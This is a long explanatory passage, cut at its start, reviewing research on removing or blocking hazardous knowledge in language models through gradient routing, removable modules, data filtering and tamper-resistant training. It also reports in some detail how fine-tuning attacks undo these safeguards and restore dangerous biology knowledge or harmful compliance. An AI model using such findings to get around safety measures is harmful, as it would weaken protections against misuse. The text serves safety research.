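| Never frozen | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

Freezing confines the learning, since without it the model kept most of its ability after the modules were deleted. But freezing also makes the model worse at everything the developer wants to keep, so the team chose intermediate settings.

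The ratio on general stories also depends on how many general batches include a module. When none did, the ratio was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When every general batch included a module, the core came to depend on the modules, and the ratio fell to 0.79 with all of them off.

### Results from 26 million to 5 billion weights

The story model had 26 million weights and trained on two million short children's stories with 48 labeled topics. Four sensitive topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, received modules. The team compared this model with five filtered models, one trained on the other 44 topics and four each trained on those 44 plus one sensitive topic.

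| Method | Training runs | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAM | 1 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 5 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The filtered models also scored about 0.77 without ever seeing the removed topic, because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens appears in other stories too. In one example, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with the boy seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

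The separation weakened slightly as the team added modules. When the number of topics increased from 4 to 20, the ratio on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, while performance on general stories hardly changed.

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. Each module had 49 million weights. One GRAM run roughly matched five filtered models on general text, on the domains kept and on the domains removed, while training the five filtered models needed five times as much computing.

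This comparison slightly favors GRAM. Its training sampled the sensitive domains at three or four times their share of the data, to offset a flaw in how the software grouped examples into updates. Some of its performance on the domains it kept may come from this extra training.

The team then repeated the experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with proportionally more data for larger models. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. For both methods, the compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew. Roland and colleagues speculate that small models mostly learn the general structure of language, which they can learn from any text, while larger ones gain more from domain-specific material.

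Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, even though the ratio falls. The ratio compares each model with a complete model of the same size, and the complete models improve faster. For a developer worried about misuse, what the model can do matters more than how far it lags behind a complete model.

The evidence is also more limited for the largest models, with only one run per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion weights. GRAM's performance on virology with the module on rose sharply at 5 billion, but the team also corrected how it grouped examples at that size. In a separate test with 200 million weights, the same correction raised the ratio on active domains from 0.75 to 1.11, so the jump probably has little to do with size.

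### Modules compared with adapters

Freezing weights can also do much of this. Roland and colleagues trained a base model on general text only, froze it, and trained one LoRA adapter for each sensitive domain. Labeled hazardous text never updates the base weights, so removing the adapters restores exactly the filtered model. At 800 million weights, this method performed about as well as GRAM on general text and on both kept and removed domains, and its results stayed close to those of filtering at all seven model sizes.

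If the labels are accurate and the sensitive data is scarce, a developer may therefore not need gradient routing. Roland and colleagues caution that their setting favors adapters, which may lack the capacity to learn from much larger amounts of data. In the story experiment, the adapter method reached a ratio of only 0.84 on general stories, against 0.94 for GRAM with the same total computing. Changing the kind of module made little difference, whether the team built GRAM's modules as adapters or replaced the adapters on a frozen model with small MLPs.

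Four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate training run for each. GRAM did better than LoRA adapters when several domains were on together. With all four modules on, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though it had never trained with all of them active. Adding the four LoRA adapters together made performance worse in every category. Roland and colleagues do not know why GRAM's modules combine better. GRAM also confined learning better when half the labels were missing.

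### Removing single documents

Giving each source its own module is impractical when a developer might have to remove any one of millions of documents, for instance after a copyright or privacy complaint. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, solve this by letting documents share removable units, called sinks, in different combinations. Each layer of their main model has 8,000 sinks and 500 units that all documents use. Every document also uses 100 of the sinks. A random number generator seeded with the document's title picks them, so the same title always gets the same sinks.

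The method masks activations in the forward pass, and each document updates both the shared units and its own sinks. Facts unique to a document still end up mostly in its sinks, because updates from other documents tend to overwrite them in the shared units. A sink is active for only one document in 80, so it retains these facts more easily. Once the sinks predict a fact well, the gradient no longer pushes the shared units to learn it, as with the weight a once b had reached 1. Facts that many documents repeat accumulate in the shared units.

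Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. To make it forget an article, they replaced the article's sinks with those of the most similar article. They then tested whether it had forgotten by measuring the ratio of the probability it gave to a correct answer to the average probability it gave to plausible wrong answers. For facts found only in the original article, this ratio mostly fell toward zero, while facts that appeared in several articles were largely unaffected. The results broadly matched those of a model retrained without the article.

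The team also trained a second model on web text sorted into 5,000 topics, with the Harry Potter books as one more topic. When they removed the books by turning off their sinks, the model's loss on the books matched that of a model that had never seen them. The method did not measurably lower scores on four general benchmarks, which averaged 56.0 percent, compared with 55.5 percent for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

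These tests switched sinks off without deleting them, which would not protect a downloadable model. A developer can permanently zero an article's sinks, but other documents use them too. Two articles share only 1.25 of their 100 sinks on average, so deleting one article should do little harm to any other. But if the sinks are chosen at random, deleting 80 articles would zero about 63 percent of the pool.

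The method is also a poor fit for dangerous knowledge that appears in many documents, because it keeps shared facts in the shared units. The Harry Potter test suggests that developers could get around this by treating a whole hazardous topic as one source. But they would have to define that source before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle deletion requests that don't match a predefined source.

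### Adding removable experts to a finished model

GRAM and SGTM reserve weights before pretraining, so they don't help a developer whose model already has the hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, published in October 2026, tries to move this knowledge after pretraining. Its method, REX, starts with a mixture-of-experts model and counts how often the model uses each expert on hazardous text and on general text. In every layer, REX copies the eight experts most associated with hazardous text. The copies become the removable experts, and REX scales down the originals to weaken the knowledge they hold.

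Further training uses the masks described earlier. General text also bypasses the new experts, so the original ones learn to work without them and gradually lose hazardous knowledge because nothing reinforces it. Two extra loss terms train the routers to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and general tokens elsewhere. Finally, the developer deletes the new experts and applies a light RMU cleanup to what remains.

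The researchers tested three open models with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25 percent:

| Model state | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| After deleting the new experts | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| After RMU cleanup alone | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| After deletion and cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

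Deletion alone left much of the knowledge in place, both in the original experts and in shared parts that the masked training never updated. The cleanup accounts for more of the immediate drop in score, although deletion helps more once someone trains the model further. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its score from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, which shows that they hold real knowledge. Removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts from Intern-S2, instead of the new ones, barely changed its score.

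The paper's headline figure for general damage is a drop of less than 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, when Qwen3.5's new experts are removed. Compared with the original model, the score fell by 5.2 points, from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects make up 15 percent of the questions but account for 57 to 75 percent of the decrease. Intern-S2 scored 68.2 percent on those subjects after the full method, compared with 85.8 percent after cleanup alone. As with SGTM's 38 percent penalty on neighboring subjects, removing dangerous biology knowledge also removed a good deal of ordinary biology knowledge.

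### Use in commercial models

AE Studio led the work on GRAM in collaboration with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that the company has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of the largest models, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it would add complexity developers may prefer to avoid.

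It is also unclear whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot, since GRAM's experiments stopped after pretraining. Among these methods, the only evidence comes from REX. Its researchers put the removable experts back, fine-tuned the complete models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and then deleted the experts again. Deletion still lowered the hazardous biology scores by 24 to 39 points. That fine-tuning used fixed examples of good answers, and the researchers had first removed the life-science material from them.

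## The case that blocked learning moves elsewhere

Sceptics expect a large network's unprotected weights to learn whatever the protected ones cannot, as b did in the two-weight network while a stayed frozen. Their general argument compares how many directions the weights can still move in with how many directions a behavior requires.

### Counting the open directions

Suppose a network has n weights, and a behavior requires them to satisfy m independent conditions, each an equation such as "the output for this input must be 1". Each condition normally removes one dimension from the set of solutions, leaving n − m dimensions. With three weights, one condition leaves a surface, two leave a curve, and three leave isolated points.

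Now suppose the developer closes k directions, by freezing k weights or by projecting k directions out of every update. Training can move only in the n − k dimensions that remain, and the behavior still imposes its m conditions there. Solutions generically remain, meaning in all but specially arranged cases, as long as

n − k ≥ m

Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a version of this count for networks without closed directions. If a network has n weights and trains on d < n examples with one output number each, the weight settings that fit every example exactly generically form a set of n − d dimensions. The theorem assumes that the output varies smoothly with the weights, and the set may be empty. Cooper ruled out an empty set only for simple networks whose last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples.

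*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Li, Farkhoor and colleagues, 2018) describes a task with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must sum to 1, the second to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions. A developer could block updates along 990 randomly chosen directions, and training could still succeed using the remaining ten. Blocking one more would leave nine directions to meet ten conditions, and there would almost certainly be no solution. When Li and colleagues ran the task, solutions first appeared at exactly ten trainable directions.

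A language model has far more weights than there are conditions to meet. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and is trained on 1,000 harmful examples of 500 tokens each. With one condition per token, m is 500,000. Freezing 7 of 32 layers removes at most 1.75 billion directions and leaves more than 6 billion. The developer would have to freeze more than 99.99 percent of the weights for the count to rule out the behavior, which would also leave very few weights for learning the customer's task.

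### Where the count can fail

The count assumes that the closed directions have no special relation to the behavior. In the 1,000-weight task, freezing all 100 weights of the first group closes only 100 directions, but it fixes their sum, so training fails unless they already sum to 1. Projecting out a single direction, the one in which all 100 weights rise together, has the same effect. But freezing 99 weights in every group closes 990 directions and blocks nothing, because the last weight in each group can still bring the sum to its target. Anyone who freezes a few layers to protect refusals is assuming that harmful learning requires a change that only those layers can make, as the task requires a change in the first group's sum.

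The solutions must also extend far enough to meet the open directions. Suppose two weights must satisfy a² + b² = 1, which describes a circle. If a developer freezes a at 0.5, setting b to about 0.87 still solves the equation. If a is frozen at 2, no value of b works, even though there is one open direction for one condition. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) proved that the count is exact when the solutions form a flat set such as a line or a plane. A random choice of open directions then meets the solutions with probability 1 if there are at least m open directions, and with probability 0 otherwise. If the solutions all lie within some finite distance, as on the circle, a random restriction is never certain to leave a solution within reach.

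Cooper's theorem applies only when a model has more weights than examples, and pretraining often uses far more tokens than a model has weights. Some redundancy remains even then, because a network can split the work of one hidden unit between two identical copies. As with a and b, only the sum of the copies' outgoing weights matters. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that when a network with one hidden layer has h more units than a task requires, the perfect solutions form a connected set of flat pieces, each with at least h dimensions, even with unlimited data.

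### How few directions learning needs

Counting one condition per token probably overstates m, because examples resemble one another and a behavior doesn't have to be perfect. Li and colleagues measured how many directions a task needs, which they call its intrinsic dimension. They picked d random directions, trained the network only along those, and raised d until it reached 90 percent of an unrestricted network's performance. A network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 directions to classify handwritten digits, so closing 99.6 percent of its directions did not stop it from learning. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the number of directions needed differed by a factor of only 1.33, so almost all the extra weights in the larger networks were spare.

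Fully matching the unrestricted network was much harder and sometimes required nearly all the directions. A restriction can therefore make a model worse at a behavior without stopping the model from learning it.

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to pretrained language models. RoBERTa-Large, which has about 355 million weights, needed only 207 trained numbers to reach 90 percent of its full score at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. That threshold is low, because guessing on a yes-or-no task already earns a good part of the score. More important for relocation, models needed steadily fewer trained numbers as pretraining went on, and larger models tended to need fewer than smaller ones. If that pattern holds for unwanted behaviors, blocking learning will get harder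 as models improve.

In more recent experiments on training models to reason, described in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze every original weight and used reinforcement learning to train one list of numbers per layer. Each list is added to its layer's activations. For a model with 8 billion weights, the lists contain roughly 130,000 numbers in total, equal to about 0.0016 percent of the weights. These models were as accurate on mathematical reasoning as models in which all the weights were trained.

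Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. Their adapter multiplies a few trained numbers by fixed random tables and applies the result throughout the model. With reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved as follows:

| Numbers trained | Average score on six mathematics tests |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.3% |
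| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| All 7.6 billion weights | 55.2% |

Thirteen numbers produced about two thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight.

These adapters don't show that a model can learn a behavior through any small set of trainable directions. Both methods act on every layer, and Morris and colleagues built theirs around the directions in which each weight matrix has its largest effect. Freezing particular layers is a different restriction, and the only way to test it is to train the rest of the model on unwanted data.

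### Whether safety has directions of its own

Protection could still work if harmful learning had to use a few directions that useful learning hardly touched. A developer could then block updates along those directions and allow the rest. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

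They started, as Safe LoRA does, from the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training. They ranked the directions in this difference by how much of the change each accounts for, and also tried the difference produced by training on safe answers alone. After fine-tuning the models on mathematics problems, harmful answers, or a mixture with 20 percent harmful data, they measured accuracy on mathematics problems and had another model score the harmfulness of answers to dangerous requests from 1 to 5.

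Harmful updates lay along the alignment directions no more than useful ones did. Keeping only the part of an update along the top directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large random part, for both mathematical skill and harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these are simply the directions in which changing the weights strongly affects behavior.

The mixed data most closely resembled the problem a fine-tuning company faces. In the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, training on the mixture raised mathematics accuracy from 61 to 73 percent and the harm score from 1.47 to 1.99. Keeping only the part of the update along the top half of the alignment directions gave 65 percent and 1.69, so both effects shrank. Removing the alignment directions and keeping the rest reduced mathematical skill more than removing random directions did, while harmfulness fell at about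 the same rate in both cases.

The team might have tested the wrong directions, so it also compared the main directions of the updates with each other. The harmful and useful updates overlapped most, except in the models trained only on safe answers, where the useful and safety updates did. If safety had its own region of weight space, alignment training and harmful training should both act on it, in opposite ways, and the safety and harmful updates should overlap most. Similarly, the activations for two sets of harmful prompts were not always closer to each other than to the activations for mathematics problems.

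This undermines the idea of protecting a subspace. If harmful and useful learning share their most effective directions, blocking those directions to prevent harmful learning also impairs useful learning. But the study looked only for linear subspaces, and it projected the updates after fine-tuning. It therefore shows that harmful learning is spread out, not that this learning shifts to other directions when a developer blocks some during training.

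The results are also hard to reconcile with those of Safe LoRA, which removed most of the harm from a Llama-2 adapter and kept nearly all of its skill at summarizing. The two teams used different tasks and measures of harm, and Hsu and colleagues projected only seven layers in that test. Refusal may also change more abruptly than mathematical skill does. Weakening an update slightly could then restore many refusals while barely reducing a skill that improves gradually.

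### Finding a behavior and changing it

Protecting a behavior also assumes that training would change it in the same place where a developer finds it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested a related assumption on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights.

They located each fact with causal tracing, which first adds random noise to the subject of a sentence. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The method then restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. If it returns, those layers presumably carry the fact.

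Next, the team used an editing method called ROME, which changes one table of weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. On average, edits to layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the possible increase in the false answer's probability, and edits to every other layer tested, except the last of the 28, achieved more than 96 percent. Knowing where tracing had located a fact barely helped predict which edits would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Tracing did little better when the team tried to erase or strengthen facts.

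Hase and colleagues offer a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." If so, freezing the layers that hold a model's knowledge of a subject would not stop it from storing new facts about that subject in other layers. The evidence covers only short factual sentences, though. ROME is also a targeted edit, while fine-tuning has to find a suitable change by following gradients. Some layers consistently worked better than others, so layers are not interchangeable.

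Sceptics can also point to self-repair, in which a network partly compensates for losing a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the effect in several model families when they ablated single attention heads. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

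This is weaker support for relocation than it first appears, because self-repair happens while the weights stay fixed, so no learning has moved. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) also questions whether the network is using a backup at all. Suppose one component adds 5 to the score of the correct answer and a later one always subtracts 40 percent of that, for a total of 3. Deleting the first component also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by 3 instead of 5. The drop is smaller because the later component has nothing left to subtract from, even though it looks like a backup. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, such as the outputs of single neurons. They found that 68 responded in proportion to the signal from the main component, and 52 of those opposed it.

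In the same experiments, one or two neurons in each model accounted for more than half of the true-or-false judgment. This gives some support for restricting updates in one part of a model, because it shows that a behavior can be heavily concentrated in a few neurons once training is finished. It doesn't show that a model in training would need those particular neurons to learn the behavior.

### Whether training finds the other solutions

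The count shows that solutions exist, but training still has to find them. Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, tested this by training small image classifiers along random directions and recording how often they reached a given accuracy. The success rate jumped from near 0 to near 1 as the number of directions in which the weights could move passed a threshold, which was a small fraction of the total. Above that threshold, training found the remaining solutions quite reliably in these networks.

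The threshold rose with the accuracy required and fell when the network had already trained for a few steps without restrictions. Larsen and colleagues explain both effects with the formula

threshold ≈ n − w²

where w measures how large the set of good-enough solutions looks from the starting point. A stricter target makes the set smaller, and a closer start makes it look larger. A pretrained model may start close to many behaviors, which would make them easy to reach through whatever directions remain open.

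Blocking directions can still slow training. If a developer blocks a random 99 percent of them, about 1 percent of the gradient's squared length remains on average, so a small step at the usual learning rate lowers the loss about a hundredth as much. A higher learning rate can make up some of the difference. Freezing 22 percent of the weights would slow the first steps by only about 22 percent if the gradient were spread evenly, and by much more if most of it fell on the frozen weights. A delay could be enough to protect a customer whose training run is short and includes a few harmful examples, but someone determined to teach the behavior can keep training.

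The count also supports the defenders' view that training can avoid accidental damage to refusals, if the customer's data never rewards harmful answers. In that case, the model has to satisfy m conditions for the new task and r more to keep its refusals. Solutions that do both generically exist as long as n − k is at least m + r, which is easily true of a large network.

### What small adapters can teach

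The adapter experiments may also be weak evidence about learning something new. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model already knew how to solve the problems and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. The thirteen trained numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as 26 letters of text, so they could not have held much mathematics. Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained numbers for the same performance.

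The training method also mattered. Training 13 numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's score on grade-school word problems from 76 to 91 percent, while training them to imitate written solutions raised it only to 83 percent. The paper elsewhere gives the same model a starting score of 88 percent, so the gains may be smaller. Imitation needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues think this is because imitation makes the model absorb many details of each solution that don't help it get the answer right.

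The adapter evidence is therefore strongest for propensities and for abilities a model already has. A model that refuses to answer may still be able to, so a very small change could undo the refusal. An adapter of 13 numbers is too small to hold new facts about a pathogen, but a developer who freezes a few layers still leaves billions of weights trainable, which is ample room for them. For capabilities, the case that learning moves elsewhere depends on the capacity of those remaining weights and on editing results such as those of Hase and colleagues.

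None of this applies directly to deleting parameters. After the developer deletes b from the two-weight network, a solution still exists at a = 1, but a stays at 0 unless someone trains it. Relocation could make the deletion fail only if other weights had already learned the behavior, and absorption should make that less likely. But if someone trains the released model again, every remaining weight can change and the count applies in full.

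## The case for withholding data or hardening the weights

So many directions remain open that anyone who retrains a released model can probably teach it almost anything eventually. Some developers therefore focus less on where updates land than on how much work retraining would take. That work depends on how much the model still has to learn and how well each training step teaches it. Developers can increase the amount to learn by leaving hazardous text out of pretraining. Hardening, also called tamper resistance, instead alters the finished weights so that further training works poorly.

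Unlike freezes and masks, filtering and hardening still have an effect after people download the weights. A tiny adapter can bring out information already in a model, but if filtering kept the facts about a pathogen out of the training data, whoever retrains the model has to supply them.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough public test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and removed text related to biological threats from some of the models' training data.

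The filter has up to two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from scientific papers on the unwanted subjects. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data, as about 92 percent of web documents do. In the second stage, a small neural network called a classifier estimates how likely each flagged document is to be hazardous.

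The strong filter skips the classifier and removes everything the list flags, which is 8.42 percent of the web documents. The weak filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, which contain more scientific text, it uses the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents, so it removes 4.96 percent instead of 9.36 percent. Even a version that used the classifier throughout increased training compute by less than 1 percent.

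The list misses little hazardous text but also removes a lot of harmless text. On a test set of about 30,000 documents, it flagged 98 percent of the hazardous ones (its recall), but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision). The test set was unusually rich in biology, and flagging every document in it would have given a precision of 36 percent.

Ordinary web text contains far fewer hazardous documents, so precision there is probably lower still. O'Brien and colleagues had the classifier remove only the flagged documents it considered more likely hazardous than not, which amounted to 0.94 percent of the web documents. By that estimate, about eight in nine of the documents the list removed were harmless.

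Losing this text did surprisingly little damage:

| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, no options shown | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The biology questions come from WMDP-Bio, but the team dropped many that a model could answer without knowing biology. On the full test, choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. In the second column, the model rates each answer without seeing the others, and both filtered models score about as well as guessing. They do better than guessing on multiple choice, perhaps because comparing the options still reveals some answers. The weak filter's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading comprehension test, so it is not good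 evidence that filtering improves a model.

### Retraining a filtered model

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers about the withheld subjects, including the papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, to test whether they would relearn the material. The models substantially resisted relearning for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps.

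One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Before any retraining, it lowered multiple-choice scores more than filtering did. But training on Wikipedia text that contained no hazardous biology soon made circuit breaking ineffective, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. This suggests that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, whereas the filtered models lacked it.

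The team doubts that 10,000 steps is a large obstacle by itself. Anyone who can run a hundred training steps has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. Good training data may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble than this relatively harmless substitute. However, that sum includes writing the test questions, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database.

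The quality of the data also mattered. The team retrained one filtered model on the 80,000 removed documents that the classifier had rated most hazardous. This restored less of the ability than training on the same number of tokens from the scientific papers. An attacker with all the removed text could probably restore more of it.

These models were weak. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one scored about 50 percent on the public version of WMDP-Bio, and never turned them into chatbots. Filtering might limit a model less if it could work out the missing facts by reasoning, but nobody can test that with models at this scale.

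### What filtering cannot withhold

A filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. This is a serious weakness because many AI systems can now search the web.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely fixed the problem, since it impairs both the model's memory and its use of the abstract. The combination also resisted retraining better than either method alone. But no model in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the abstract.

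Filtering also seems to work poorly for propensities. When earlier researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text out of pretraining, their models were sometimes easier to manipulate after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that behaviors such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests don't depend on precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up without seeing many examples. Scientific facts, by contrast, appear in a small share of documents and are hard to guess. A model may also need some exposure to bad behavior to learn to avoid it.

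A developer also has to choose what to filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage of training. Hardening the weights doesn't require repeating that stage, so it is attractive to anyone who already has a finished model.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, prepares a model for retraining by repeatedly attacking it during development. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first suppress the model's hazardous knowledge by pushing its activations on hazardous text toward random values. They then repeat a loop 750 times:

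1. The software makes temporary copies of the model and fine-tunes them on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how well the attacks worked, using a resistance loss that is low when the attacked copies remain unsure which token comes next in hazardous text.
3. It computes the gradient of this loss in the attacked copies and applies it to the original model.
4. It adds a second gradient that preserves the model's other abilities, partly by keeping its activations on harmless text close to their earlier values.

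In the biology experiment, the update was

new weights = old weights − step size × (4 × resistance gradient + retain gradient)

The third step approximates the gradient. Calculating it exactly would require tracing how a small change to the original weights affects all 64 steps of each attack, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the attack as if it added a fixed amount to each weight, so the gradient for the attacked copy is also the gradient for the original.

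When the resistance loss rewarded a high prediction error after the attack, the model learned to make the error jump during an attacker's first few steps, but the error then fell again. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the simulated attacks from succeeding at any of their 64 steps.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. In biology, the hardened Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored an average of 35.2 percent on WMDP after an attack, compared with 64.9 percent for a model protected by RMU and 70.5 percent for the original. Accuracy on other subjects fell by 10.6 points on average across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which is a high price. The team also acknowledged that resistance varied when attackers trained adapters or used learning rates unlike those in the simulations. (The learning rate is another name for the step size.)

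TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After attacks, the hardened model complied with 63.9 percent of harmful requests that used known tricks to get around refusals, compared with 72.5 percent for the ordinary model.

### Later tests of TAR

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) reran three of the original attacks on a TAR model that its developers had released. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the biology score to about 45 percent. Qi and colleagues used the same code but ran each attack five times, shuffling the training data differently each time. For each attack, the best of the five runs scored above 60 percent. An attacker can keep the best run, so an average over many attacks makes a defense look stronger than it is.

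They also retrained the model on the data TAR had used to preserve harmless abilities. This data should not have taught the model any hazardous biology, yet it largely restored the biology score, so TAR had evidently left much of the knowledge in the weights. An earlier release scored above 45 percent without retraining when the researchers changed the prompt format and read the model's full answers.

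Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works mainly by making the start of retraining unstable. When an attack failed, the gradients in the first few steps were extremely large, and the resulting updates may have damaged the model. When those first steps stayed stable, the loss fell smoothly and most of the hazardous knowledge came back.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) focused on refusals in *TamperBench*. They attacked 21 open models in nine ways, searching for the most effective settings for each attack. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model had a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

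The released TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But even before any attack, its accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 18 percent, compared with 45 percent for the undefended model. Failure to follow the answer format accounted for 8 points of this drop, and wrong answers for the rest. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, it lowered average harmfulness after malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on two others.

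Hardening looked better against a weak attack, limited to 64 steps with 2 percent harmful data. Such an attack is close to what happens when a few harmful examples slip into a customer's data by accident. After the team tuned a version of TAR for this case, harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, neither this version of TAR nor the other defense the team tuned had much effect.

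### Building a mask into the weights

TAR shapes the outcome of retraining but doesn't choose which weights an attacker's data can change. Gradient-Sealed Unlearning (GSU) tries to control which weights can change by putting selected units into a state where they receive almost no gradient. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues describe it as a way to prevent future learning as well as remove existing knowledge. Like *Gradient Immunity*, GSU aims for a mask that stays in the released model, but without adding a component.

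GSU relies on how units in the MLP layers of many language models work. Such a unit computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and passes it through the function

φ(u) = u / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

The gradient for the weights that produce u is proportional to the slope of this function at u. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but about −0.0004 at u = −10, which makes the gradient more than a thousand times smaller. If hazardous text makes u strongly negative, it can barely change these weights. On harmless text, u may be larger, and the unit can then learn normally.

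To choose the units, the developer briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on a sample of the forbidden material and records where u rises most. The developer then trains the original model with three losses. The first pushes u below a negative threshold in the chosen units when the model processes forbidden text, the second suppresses forbidden answers, and the third preserves ordinary abilities.

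Before building this defense, Li and colleagues tested an ordinary gradient mask on a model with 2 billion weights. They trained the model on new facts about invented authors while blocking updates to the 10 percent of units in each layer that seemed most likely to learn them. The mask reduced what the model learned by 24 percent, more than masking an equal number of random units did, so the choice of units mattered. But the rest of the network still learned most of what the whole network had.

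The finished method only partially seals its units. In the same model, the average size of the slope in the chosen units fell by about 24 percent on forbidden text. Training can also change earlier layers, which alters a sealed unit's inputs and can raise u again.

After 125 steps of retraining, the model defended with GSU scored 34.13 percent on the hazardous biology test, close to the 34.83 percent for RMU and well below the 65.36 percent for the undefended model. RMU did slightly better than GSU on the experiment's other two measures. Other teams have undone RMU in a few dozen steps, so this attack was probably too weak to show whether sealing adds any protection.

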